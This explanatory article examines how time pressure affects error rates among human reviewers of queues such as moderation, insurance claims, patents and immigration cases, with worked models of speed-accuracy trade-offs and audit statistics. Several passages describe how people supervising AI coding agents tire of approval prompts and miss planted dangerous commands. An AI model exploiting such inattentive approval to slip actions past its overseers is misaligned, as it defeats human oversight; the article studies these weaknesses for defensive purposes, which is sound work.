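# Time pressure and decision quality among human reviewers of high-volume queues

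## What a review queue is and how it runs short of time

A review queue holds items waiting for a person to decide on them one by one. An item may be a patent application, an insurance claim, a reported post, a hospital scan, an asylum case or a command that an AI program proposes to run. The reviewer looks at it, chooses one of the decisions the rules permit, and moves on to the next. In many queues, items arrive faster than the reviewers could study them carefully. Researchers have used promotions, quotas, deadlines and sudden jumps in workload to study how this shortage of time affects how often decisions are wrong and in which direction.

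Content moderation is a clear example of a review queue. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) describes a process in which anyone can report a post, software routes the report to a team by language or type of violation, and each reviewer works through a queue of reported posts, passing some to specialists. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, notes that posts typically wait between referral and review because resources are limited and the volume can be large. The decision may then be appealed.

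Reviewers' options differ from queue to queue. A moderator can remove a post or leave it up, and an immigration judge who runs out of time that day can reschedule a case. US patent applications are legally presumed to meet the requirements, so an examiner who does not set out a ground for rejection must grant the patent, as Frakes and Wasserman (2014) point out in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*. Later checks also vary and can be limited. Federal courts review only about 3% of the decisions that US disability judges make, according to *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*.

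### The reviewers and the time they have

Tania Chatterjee, a doctoral student, interviewed moderators in India who check posts from several continents. The moderators routinely got around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, which left 15 to 20 seconds for each, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025).

Insurance claims reviewers decide whether an insurer will pay for a treatment, and in many US states a doctor must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. How long this takes depends on what counts as a review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They signed off batches of claims that software had flagged, without opening the patients' files, so the average is hardly a measure of reading speed. Cigna called the description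 of doctors rejecting claims unexamined "incorrect", and said the process automatically approves and pays 94% of the claims that enter it. Both figures can be true, since the 1.2-second average covers only denials. Cigna allowed more time for other requests. Internal dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorization, the approval that an insurer requires before an expensive treatment, according to a later ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group.

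Disability judges at the US Social Security Administration decide whether a person's impairments prevent them from working. Immigration judges decide whether a person may stay in the country. In 2013 the average disability judge decided nearly 540 cases, more than two per workday, and the average immigration judge resolved matters for more than 1,000 people. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* gives those counts and defines high-volume adjudication as adjudication in which caseloads and staffing leave no more than a minimal amount of time for each case.

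Radiologists work through lists of scans and check each one for signs of disease, which most scans in a screening programme do not show.

The newest queue belongs to people who supervise AI agents, programs built on a language model that carry out tasks such as writing and running software. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes how a developer working with an agent has to check both the code it produces and its requests to run commands, open files or install other software. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. These users have no official time limit, but every prompt they stop to read delays the work they want done.

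US patent examiners, at the other end of the range, spend an average of 19 hours on an application, about four thousand times what a moderator in Chatterjee's study has for a post. In that time they have to read the application, search earlier patents and publications, write a rejection, answer the applicant's arguments and often hold an interview with the applicant's attorney. Even this can be too little time. Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners search less and grant more as promotions reduce their allotted hours.

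### The capacity arithmetic

The time budget, meaning the time a reviewer can afford for one item, follows from three numbers:

time per item = (reviewers × working minutes per reviewer) ÷ items arriving

Five reviewers who each work 360 minutes a day have 1,800 minutes between them. If 600 items arrive in a day, they can spend an average of 3 minutes on each. If 1,800 arrive and the reviewers have to clear them all, the average falls by two thirds, to 1 minute per item, even though no manager has told anyone to hurry.

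A quota is the number of items a reviewer is expected to finish in a set period, so it determines the average time available for each item. A target of 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift allows a moderator about 19 seconds per item without breaks, or about 14 seconds if breaks and meetings leave 360 minutes for reviewing.

These are averages, which are not very informative when a queue mixes one-line comments with hour-long videos. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from a professional association for people who do this work, notes that teams mostly use averages on groups of broadly similar reviews. The guide also separates review time, which the reviewer spends on the item, from response time, which runs from the report to the decision and is usually mostly waiting. A long response time doesn't imply a long review. A patent applicant, for example, may wait several years for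 a decision that took an examiner 19 hours.

### What gives way when arrivals exceed capacity

Suppose a sound decision takes 3 minutes, 1,800 items arrive every day, and five reviewers can properly decide 600 of them. The organisation can let the backlog grow, cut the time per item, skip or sort items, or add capacity.

If the reviewers keep to 3 minutes, the backlog (the items that have arrived and still lack a decision) grows by 1,200 a day. After a five-day week it holds 6,000 items, ten days of work even if nothing more came in. Real shortfalls are smaller, but they add up in the same way. *Improving patent inventory and pendency* (2025), a set of slides from the US Patent and Trademark Office, reports that filings of ordinary patent applications rose about 3.7% from 2021 through 2024, while the unexamined backlog grew about 21.7%. A backlog keeps growing for as long as output stays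 below arrivals, even if arrivals have stopped rising.

If the organisation will not accept a backlog, the time per item falls, in the example to 1 minute. US immigration courts partly did this in 2026 with "mega" hearings, days on which one judge has more than 50 cases. *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* (Gonzalez and Mayes-Osterman, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the courts held more than 1,300 of them in June, nearly three times as many as a year before. A judge in Texas had about 90 cases on one day's list and gave most of them less than five minutes. On the same day a judge in Utah had 159, which would come to 3 minutes each over eight hours. Even with such short hearings, and with more than 20 people failing to appear, the Texas judge did not finish the list and rescheduled a handful of people who had waited over eight hours.

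Reviewers can also skip items, often without deciding to. Chatterjee saw moderators take the posts they could assess quickly and leave the complex ones outstanding. In triage, an organisation deliberately sorts items by risk and spends its scarce review time on some of them. Meta ranks content for review by its severity, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. In the worked example, a manager could keep the full 3 minutes for the 450 riskiest items. That uses 1,350 of the 1,800 minutes and leaves 20 seconds for each of the other 1,350 items, so it is worthwhile only if the sorting is accurate.

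*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents by comparing two software guards that decide which of an agent's actions a person must approve. One requests approval five times and the other hundreds of times. The paper argues that the second guard, which most people would call safer, uses up the attention needed for the one dangerous action, because by the three-hundredth harmless request the person is used to clicking "approve". This is a thought experiment, but software makers have already acted on similar reasoning. In August 2026, Anthropic switched users on most of its plans to a mode in which a classifier does most of the screening (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

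The remaining response is to add capacity. Giving all 1,800 items their 3 minutes would take fifteen reviewers instead of five, or a tool that does two thirds of the work. The obstacle is money. Frakes and Wasserman note that, with a fixed budget, the patent office processes fewer applications if it spends more time on each, and they suggested raising fees. The immigration courts did get more judges. EOIR (2026), the Justice Department office that runs them, announced that it had hired over 300 permanent judges in fiscal year 2026, completed nearly 974,000 cases and cut the backlog by over 678,000 since January 2025. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the new judges, because the crowded hearing days came in the same period. The share of people who missed their hearings also doubled in that period, from about 20% to 40%, and a judge can close an absent person's case very quickly.

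Organisations under strain tend to try several responses at once, and these can work against each other. The US patent office is a current example. Its backlog peaked at about 838,000 applications in January 2025. The office then required examiners to review more applications, cut their training, gave them AI search tools and set out to hire more of them. USPTO (2026) reported in April that first decisions had outnumbered new filings within a fiscal year for the first time in nearly a decade, and that the office had exceeded its quality targets. By August the backlog was down to about 756,000. But GAO's *Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality*, a November 2026 report from the congressional audit office, found that the average wait for a final decision had lengthened by 11% since January 2025. The backlog counts only applications awaiting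 a first decision, so it can shrink while later stages slow down. Yearly attrition among examiners had risen from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal 2025, and the examiners' union and former officials told the auditors that the heavier workload could keep it high. Each departure reduces the office's capacity to review applications. In focus groups for an earlier GAO report, *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts* (2025), examiners said that they put the number of applications reviewed ahead of the quality of the review.

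### Right and wrong decisions

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A false approval lets a bad item through, such as a patent on something already known. A false rejection refuses a good item, such as a valid insurance claim. In medical reading, these errors are a missed abnormality and a false alarm. Moderation teams call them false negatives and false positives, respectively. The numbers below describe a hypothetical queue of 1,000 items, 20 of them bad.

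| | Bad items | Good items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects | 15 | 49 (false rejections) | 64 |
| Reviewer approves | 5 (false approvals) | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of items in the queue that are bad. In a queue of 1,000 items with a prevalence of 2%, 20 items are bad and 980 are good. A reviewer who catches three quarters of the bad items and rejects 5% of the good ones makes 64 rejections, of which 49 are mistakes. Most of the rejections are mistakes because good items far outnumber bad ones.

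The threshold is how strong the evidence against an item must be before the reviewer rejects it. If this reviewer began to reject on weaker evidence, the result might be 18 bad items caught and 147 good ones refused. Under the standard statistical model of such judgements, that is exactly the same skill with a different leaning. Sensitivity is the skill itself: how well the reviewer tells bad items from good ones, whatever the leaning towards yes or no. A reviewer with higher sensitivity could catch the 18 and still refuse only 49. (Doctors often use the word for the share of abnormal cases caught, which anyone can raise to 100% by rejecting everything.)

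Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny an AI agent's commands against the clock. Across 409,000 decisions, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% of players did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. The other players who caught every threat did so partly because their threshold for blocking was so low that they also blocked many safe commands. Experienced professionals differ in their thresholds too. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, which calls the threshold a "cutpoint", suggests that federal judges may draw the line between disability and no disability in a different place from the disability judges they review, because federal judges see only claims that were denied.

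An approval rate is therefore a poor guide to error. The reviewer in the table approves 93.6% of items. Someone who rejected 64 items at random would have the same approval rate but would catch, on average, about one bad item instead of 15. The rate also depends on how common bad items are. About 34% of the commands in Wauters's game were threats, and at that prevalence the reviewer in the table would approve only 71%, with the same skill and threshold. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, but that figure is as consistent with attentive users and a well-behaved agent as with users who have stopped reading. Telling these apart requires knowing which items were bad. Anthropic later had a dangerous command planted in the sessions of 1,053 testers and reported that 143 of them caught it.

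The overall error rate can also mislead. The reviewer in the table makes 54 mistakes in 1,000 items, or 5.4%, while a reviewer who approved every item unread would make only 20. When bad items are rare, approving everything can produce a lower error rate than reviewing them, unless false approvals and false rejections are counted separately and weighted by the harm they do. TSPA gives the example of posts that signal an imminent risk of serious physical harm, where it may be worth accepting several false rejections to avoid one false approval.

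Likewise, a rise in approvals under time pressure does not by itself show that decisions got worse, because reviewers may have been refusing too many good items before. To infer from more patents that there were more invalid ones, Frakes and Wasserman had to assume that examiners with enough time reach the right answer on average. As further evidence, they found that when examiners had fewer hours, owners generally renewed the resulting patents less often and later patents cited them less often.

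## How less time changes a single decision

People can decide faster if they accept more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* (2021) lists monkeys, rodents and insects among the animals that show it. The number of extra mistakes a lost minute causes depends on how much time the reviewer started with.

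### Gathering evidence up to a bound

The drift-diffusion model is the usual description of the trade-off between speed and accuracy. In this model, a reviewer reading an insurance claim keeps a running total of the evidence for paying or refusing it. Most of the file points to the right answer, but some of it misleads, so the total fluctuates as it grows. The reviewer pays the claim if the total moves a certain distance, called the bound, to one side of its starting point, and refuses it if the total moves the same distance to the other side. A hurried reviewer sets a low bound and decides sooner, with a greater chance that a few misleading details have carried the total to the wrong side.

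Three numbers describe the process:

- *v*, the drift rate, is how fast evidence for the right answer builds up on average. It is high for a clear item and low for an unclear one.
- *s*, the noise, is the size of the random swings.
- *a*, the bound, is the distance from the starting point to either decision.

If the total starts midway between the two decisions, the formulas that Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016) give in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* come to this, in the symbols above:

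error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2*av*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*/*s*²)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, climbs from 0 towards 1 as the number in the brackets grows. With *v* and *s* both set to 1 and time in arbitrary units, four bounds give these results:

| Bound | Mean decision time | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.93 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 1.36 | 5% |
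| 1 | 0.76 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 27% |

Lowering the bound from 2 to 1.5 saves 0.57 units of time per item and adds about 3 mistakes per 100 items. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 saves slightly less time and adds 15. Cutting the same amount of time therefore adds few mistakes when reviewers have ample time and many when they are already short of it. The difference is much smaller when time is cut by the same percentage. Halving the time adds about 7 mistakes per 100 items from the top row and about 9 from the third.

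How much time is enough depends on the work. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (2016), observers could match faces within 4 or 2 seconds, but their accuracy dropped when the target was 1 second, and 6 of the 20 could not keep up that pace throughout the experiment.

The noise also means that a reviewer may get an item wrong today and right tomorrow. *Errors in visual search* (2024) found that misses of clearly visible targets were almost entirely random in this sense. People were more likely to miss the same target again if it was hard to see.

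Reviewers take longer on unclear items and still get them wrong more often. If the drift rate halves and the bound stays at 1, the mean time rises from 0.76 to 0.92 and the error rate from 12% to 27%. A reviewer's slowest decisions can therefore be the least accurate, even though more time on any of those items would help. Anyone who compares quick and slow decisions in a queue's records could wrongly conclude that slowness causes mistakes. Comparisons between people can show the reverse, as in *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads* (2025), which found that participants who took longer on average were right more often.

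For some items, more study does not make the decision more accurate. At a drift rate of zero, the evidence favours neither answer, so the error rate stays at 50% whatever the bound, while doubling the bound quadruples the time. According to *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (2014), someone who has a fixed amount of time and earns a reward for each correct decision does best by gathering little evidence on very clear items and on hopeless ones, and more on those in between.

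### Poorer judgement and a shifted leaning

In the table, time pressure makes the reviewer wrong more often about both good and bad items. Sensitivity falls but the threshold stays the same, which predicts more mistakes without a shift towards approval or rejection.

The approval rate can still change. In a queue where 2% of items are bad, the reviewer in the top row would approve about 96% of items and the one in the bottom row about 72%, because most items are good and a mistake about a good item means refusing it. So if hurried reviewers approve more in a queue of mostly good items, lost sensitivity cannot be the whole explanation.

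The model predicts more errors in one direction only if a threshold moves relative to the starting point. A reviewer who leans towards approval starts the running total closer to the approval threshold. Suppose the start moves 0.3 towards approval while each threshold stays 1 from the original start. By Srivastava and colleagues' formulas, false approvals rise from 12% to 23% of bad items and false rejections fall from 12% to 6% of good ones. In the queue with 2% bad items, leaning towards the common answer cuts the average decision time from 0.76 to about 0.59 and the total number of mistakes by about half, but nearly doubles the share of bad items that get through.

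Experiments with time limits have produced both patterns. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) had 760 Americans judge whether news headlines were true, and gave about half of the participants a 6-second limit. The limit was mild, since people in a pilot study had taken a median of 6.9 seconds without one. Accuracy was 72.7% without the limit and 69.6% with it. Participants tended to call headlines false, and the limit did not measurably change this tendency.

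The threshold did move in a luggage-screening experiment by Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. They gave 45 novices either 10 or 5 seconds to search an X-ray image for a gun or knife. The 5-second group was less sensitive, with a miss rate 9.4 percentage points higher and a false-alarm rate 4.0 points higher, and it needed stronger evidence before reporting a threat. But participants knew that an unanswered bag counted as safe, and one person in the 5-second group classified bags as safe only by letting the time expire. This rule may have produced part of the shift, and a queue that passes items unless someone objects in time would have the same bias toward letting them through.

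It is less clear whether hurry also reduces how much evidence people gather per second. Researchers who use the model usually assume that telling people to hurry lowers the bound but doesn't change the drift rate. *Vision for the blind* (2020) cites six studies in which the estimated drift rate fell too. However, *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks* (2026) found that such instructions changed children's bounds but not their drift rates. If the drift rate does fall, cutting time causes more errors than the table suggests. A 20% fall would raise the error rate in the bottom row from 27% to 31%.

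### Speeding up, filtering and changing strategy

People can shorten a decision in several ways, though the model represents hurry as a single setting. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, recorded how students chose between gambles on a computer. Each choice offered four gambles with four possible outcomes. The payoffs and probabilities were in boxes that opened only while the mouse pointed at them, so the software could log what each student looked at and for how long. Every student made some choices with a time limit and others without one. The limit was 15 seconds per choice for sixteen students and 25 seconds for ten others.

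With the 25-second limit, the students mainly sped up. They spent 0.56 seconds on each box instead of 0.65 and opened 23 boxes instead of 37. Their choices were about as good overall as without a limit. With 15 seconds, they sped up further and also filtered, giving a larger share of their time to the most important information (40% on the most likely outcome, up from 37%). They also changed strategy slightly, more often comparing all four gambles on one outcome instead of working through one gamble at a time. Payne and colleagues suggested that people first speed up, then filter, and change strategy only under severe pressure, but they inferred this order from two small groups.

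A simulation in the same work indicates why changing strategy can help. It capped the number of mental steps each strategy could use and scored the results from 0 (a random choice) to 1 (a full weighing of every feature of every option). Under the tightest cap, full weighing scored only about 0.2 in one setting, because the steps ran out before it had covered all the options. A simpler rule, which checks the most important feature first and discards options that fail, fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. By analogy, a claims reviewer short of time might do better to start with the few facts that decide most claims than to read from page one until time runs out.

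Filtering works less well when the decisive fact is in an unusual place. In Rieger and colleagues' experiment, 70% of the threats were in the same quarter of the image. With 10 seconds, participants found threats equally well wherever they were, but with 5 seconds their accuracy was 4.8 percentage points lower for threats in the other quarters. The wording of an item may also matter more under time pressure. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (2026) tracked people's eyes and found that those under time pressure looked at less information and were swayed more by whether a choice was described in terms of gains or losses.

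Most queues set no time limit on each decision, and the pressure comes from the other items waiting. *When time is money* tested this kind of pressure by making delay costly. People mostly adapted well, but those whose goal was accuracy ended up with a lower expected payoff than those whose goal was to save effort. Taking more care over one item can make the overall result worse when it uses up time that other items need.

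### When bad items are rare

A reviewer's threshold also depends on how often bad items turn up. In a 2005 image-search experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. It matters for screening because targets there are even rarer, with about three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016).

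Other researchers have found the effect many times. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) cites miss rates of 40% or more among untrained people when at most one image in ten has a target. Radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards show it too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity did not reliably change. This matches the arithmetic above, in which leaning towards the common answer reduces total mistakes but lets more bad items through.

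People seem to miss rare targets for several reasons. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026), rare targets move the starting point towards "no target" and lead people to stop searching too early. Pressing the same key repeatedly can also become a habit (*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, 2016). Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and concluded, in the words of their title, that *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

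The laboratory figures may overstate the problem in real queues. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every image whether they were right, which few workplaces can do. Without such feedback, people in some classification tasks shifted the other way, counting more items as targets when targets became rare. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results came with usable data.

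More time may not remove the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no clear difference between experiments with and without time limits, although those with strict limits may have used easier images. Wolfe's group tried several remedies, including making people answer more slowly. The only one that raised detection was mixing in short runs of images in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also raised false alarms, as one would expect if it had moved the threshold without changing sensitivity.

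### What the model leaves out

The drift-diffusion model suits quick judgements in which all the evidence is in view. A patent examiner, however, has to search for evidence, and may find nothing for hours before a single earlier patent settles the question. An examiner who finds no ground for rejection must grant the patent, so a shorter search leads to more approvals even if the examiner's standards have not changed. Where a reviewer must instead find grounds for approval, a shorter search would lead to more refusals.

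The model also assumes that both decisions take the same amount of work. But many reviewers have to write out their reasons for only one of them, and when time is short, this extra work can itself shift the threshold in favour of the easier decision.

The drift-diffusion model's basic formulas also leave out learning. The students Payne and colleagues tested chose worse under the 15-second limit in the first half of the session, but had largely caught up by the second half. A moderator who has seen the same scam a hundred times can recognise it at a glance, which the model would represent as a higher drift rate. Hour-long experiments may therefore exaggerate how much a time limit harms experienced reviewers' decisions on routine items, and they cannot show the effects of months of hurrying.

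The formulas take the bound as given, but in practice it depends partly on what reviewers gain or lose from their decisions. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that rewards weaken the low-prevalence effect. Sultan and colleagues paid participants for each headline they judged correctly. A quota counts finished items whether or not the decisions are right, so it can give reviewers a reason to set the bound lower than the workload alone would require.

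## How reviewer error is measured

An organisation can easily count finished items, but to count the wrong ones, someone has to work out the right decision, and for most items nobody does. A refused applicant may appeal, but an approved one has no reason to, so false approvals stay hidden unless someone else has the motive and money to object. For example, a company accused of infringing a patent can ask a board inside the US patent office to cancel it. Yet opponents challenge fewer than 1% of patents there, according to office data in GAO's *Intellectual Property* (April 2025), the report mentioned earlier for its focus groups of examiners.

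Researchers and managers estimate error from partial evidence. They can re-review a sample of items, count reversals on appeal, compare reviewers with each other, wait for later events to show whether a decision was right, or plant items whose right answer they already know.

### Audit samples

An audit sample is a random set of decided items that someone reviews again more carefully. Because the sample is random, its error rate estimates the error rate for the whole queue, including mistaken approvals that nobody would have complained about.

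An audit can find no mistakes even when reviewers make them regularly. Suppose an auditor rechecks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistakes. If 1% of all decisions were wrong, the chance of this result would be about 5% (0.99^300). The audit therefore does not rule out an error rate of about 1%, which would mean 18 wrong decisions a day in a queue of 1,800 daily items.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the general rule, known as the rule of three, to surgeons reporting operations without complications. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for the error rate *p*, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly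 −3.

The limit is an upper bound on the error rate, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as a cautious estimate can cause mistakes in later calculations, and recommends combining the sample with whatever else is known. A manager who assumed a 1% error rate after every clean audit of 300 could move staff away from a queue with a worse record.

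False approvals are especially hard to find when bad items are rare. The hypothetical reviewer in the first section's table misses 5 of 20 bad items, but those 5 are spread among 936 approvals. A random sample of 300 approvals from a large queue of this kind would include 1.6 bad ones on average, and about one time in five it would include none. If the reviewer missed half of the bad items, the average would be 3.2, so an auditor who found two could not tell whether the reviewer was missing a quarter of them or half. False rejections are much easier to find, since they make up 49 of the 64 rejections. It therefore makes sense to sample approvals and rejections separately and to put most of the effort into approvals.

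The measured error rate also depends on how much of the work the auditor repeats. The USPTO manual *Quality Review Program for Examined Patent Applications* (2022) describes auditing a random sample of each examiner's approved applications, but auditors run their own search for earlier inventions on only some of them. According to a USPTO study that GAO describes, people who challenge patents before the board mostly rely on earlier inventions that the examiner had not seen. An auditor who checks the examiner's reasoning without a new search will probably miss those inventions too.

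### How the US patent office checks its examiners

Supervisors at the patent office review each examiner's work for the yearly performance rating. GAO concluded that these reviews probably overstate how well examiners meet quality standards, for several reasons:

- Supervisors do not have to choose the work at random. One examiner in a focus group had a supervisor who let examiners pick which decisions to submit, and took more care over those.
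- Supervisors may leave an error out of the rating and coach the examiner instead. Officials with experience of these reviews told GAO that they usually do so the first time or two.
- Several errors in one decision count as one.
- The office divides the number of reviews that found an error by all the decisions the examiner issued that year, including the many that nobody reviewed.

The official error rate is very hard to fail because it divides errors by all the decisions an examiner issues, including those nobody reviewed. Supervisors must review at least eight decisions a year, and an average examiner issues about 140. If all eight contain a clear error, the official error rate is 8/140, or 5.7%, which is under the 6.49% limit for a passing rating. The error rate among reviewed decisions would be 100%. An average examiner fails only if a supervisor charges errors in at least ten decisions,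 and fewer than 20% of examiners had that many reviewed in a year. In fiscal 2023, about 84% of examiners received one of the top two quality ratings.

GAO based this conclusion on the rules and the ratings and did not re-examine applications, so its report does not show how much poor work the ratings miss. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Needs to Strengthen Patent Quality Assurance Practices* (2015) had already found that an examiner could pass with errors in 75% or even 100% of the reviewed cases. Selecting cases at random would not be enough to fix this, because an examiner who gets 16% of decisions wrong would still have about a one-in-four chance of having no errors in eight reviewed cases.

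The office's published quality figures come from a separate random audit of about 12,000 decisions a year, roughly 1% of the total. For fiscal 2023, the office estimated compliance with each of the four main legal requirements at between 92% and 98%, but only 84% of patents met all four. In a sample this large, the sampling error on a figure like 84% is less than one percentage point, so the main uncertainty is whether the auditors judged correctly.

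GAO found 41 audits from fiscal 2021 to May 2024 that managers had reopened and changed, 39 of them to "compliant". The formal record gave no reason for 30 of the changes. The pattern looks bad, particularly since the results affect managers' bonuses, but the changes can hardly have affected the published figures. The office completed roughly 44,000 audits in that time, so 39 changes would raise the compliance rate by about a tenth of a percentage point.

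Mistakes that auditors miss could matter much more. An August 2025 report by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined audits of patent applications that build on earlier ones. About 82% of the auditors' findings were "compliant", and the patent office did not require anyone to check those. It was supposed to review the work of unusually lenient auditors, but its threshold was three standard deviations below the average error count, which was a negative number. One auditor found errors on obviousness, the rule against patenting obvious inventions, in only 3 of 231 decisions (about 1%), when the average was about 11%. Auditors specialise by technology, so differences in the work may explain some of that gap, but nobody had checked.

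The error rate also depends on what the auditors count as an error. For these applications, the official rate was about 17%. It would have been about 25% if it had included double patenting, in which an applicant gets a second patent on the same or an obviously similar invention.

The patent office agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations. It said it would reconsider how supervisors sample decisions and when an error should count towards a rating. It also said it would check "compliant" audits as regularly as the others. GAO still listed all eight as open in autumn 2025.

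### Reversal rates

The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that a higher reviewer overturns. It would equal the error rate among rejections if people appealed at random and the higher reviewer was always right. In practice, people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. If 30% of the people wrongly refused appeal, and 5% of the others do, there will be 30 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. An appeals panel that made no mistakes would overturn 30 of the 75, a reversal rate of 40%, although only 10% of the refusals were wrong. The table adds two changes to this example.

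| | Wrong refusals per 1,000 | Appeals | Reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 75 | 30 | 40% |
| Hurry adds 100 wrong refusals, of people who seldom appeal (5%) | 200 | 75 | 35 | 47% |
| Appealing becomes easy, and 30% of everyone appeals | 100 | 300 | 30 | 10% |

In the second row, wrong refusals double but the reversal rate barely rises. In the third, the reversal rate falls by three quarters although the reviewers' decisions are the same as before. If *e* is the share of refusals that are wrong, and *w* and *r* are the shares of wrongly and rightly refused people who appeal, the reversal rate is *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*), so the reversal rate alone is not enough to work out *e*.

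Nor does the rate include false approvals. A hurried claims reviewer who began to approve everything would have no reversals at all.

Different measures of error can give very different figures for patents. Allison, Lemley and Schwartz (2015), whom GAO cites, found that courts invalidated about 40% of the patents challenged in litigation. At the patent office's board, about a third of the patents in proceedings that ended in fiscal 2023 lost some or all of their protection. Both shares are well above the 16% error rate that the office's audit implies. Challenged patents should be worse than average, because accused companies often pay to license a strong patent and fight a weak one, so the higher shares don't necessarily contradict the audit, as some inventors believe they do. Challengers can also spend far more hours searching than an examiner has, which makes them better at finding false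 approvals, but a reversal may therefore rest on evidence that an examiner could not have found in 19 hours. The legal standard can also change after a patent is granted, so a court may cancel one that the examiner was right to approve at the time.

### Agreement between reviewers

When nobody knows the right answer, an organisation can give the same items to two reviewers and count how often they agree. The raw figure is misleading if most items get the same decision. Suppose two reviewers each approve 95% of 1,000 items and agree on 92%:

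| | Reviewer B approves | Reviewer B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A approves | 910 | 40 |
| Reviewer A rejects | 40 | 10 |

Reviewer A rejects 50 items, and reviewer B approves 40 of them. They agree on 92% of items mainly because both approve nearly everything. Two people who approved 95% at random, without reading anything, would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved:

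kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers agree on 92% of items and would agree on 90.5% by chance, their kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they had each approved half of the items, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 92% would give a kappa of 0.84. It is therefore risky to compare kappas between queues with different approval rates, or before and after a speed-up that changed the approval rate.

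How analysts convert graded judgements into yes or no also affects the result. In *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies* (2021), radiologists, radiology trainees and trainees from other fields rated emergency chest X-rays from 0 to 4 for signs of disease. When readers in any group suspected pneumonia, they most often chose 2, the middle of the scale. Whether such a reader agrees with a colleague who chose 1 or 3 depends largely on where the analyst sets the cutoff between no and yes. Both groups of trainees also suspected pneumonia in the right lung more often than the radiologists did, while trainees from other fields reported fluid around the lungs less often than the other two groups.

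If an item has one right answer and two reviewers decide it differently, at least one of them is wrong. The 80 disagreements in the table therefore mean the two reviewers made at least 80 mistakes, an average error rate of at least 4%. The true rate could be much higher, because reviewers can also agree on a wrong answer when they both overlook the same thing.

### Later outcomes and the radiologist study

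Sometimes a later event shows that a decision was wrong, as when a patient whose X-ray was read as clear returns with pneumonia. Patent researchers look at whether owners renew their patents, as Frakes and Wasserman did, or at what the European Patent Office decided about the same invention. This evidence can take years to arrive and often covers only one type of error. Court cases, for instance, cannot reveal false rejections, because nobody litigates a patent that an examiner refused.

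Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found a way to learn about both missed cases and false alarms from data that directly showed only the missed cases. They studied chest X-rays from emergency departments in the US veterans' health system. They knew how often each radiologist diagnosed pneumonia, and how often patients the radiologist had cleared were diagnosed with it within the next ten days. They could not observe false alarms directly, because a patient who is treated for pneumonia and recovers may not have had it.

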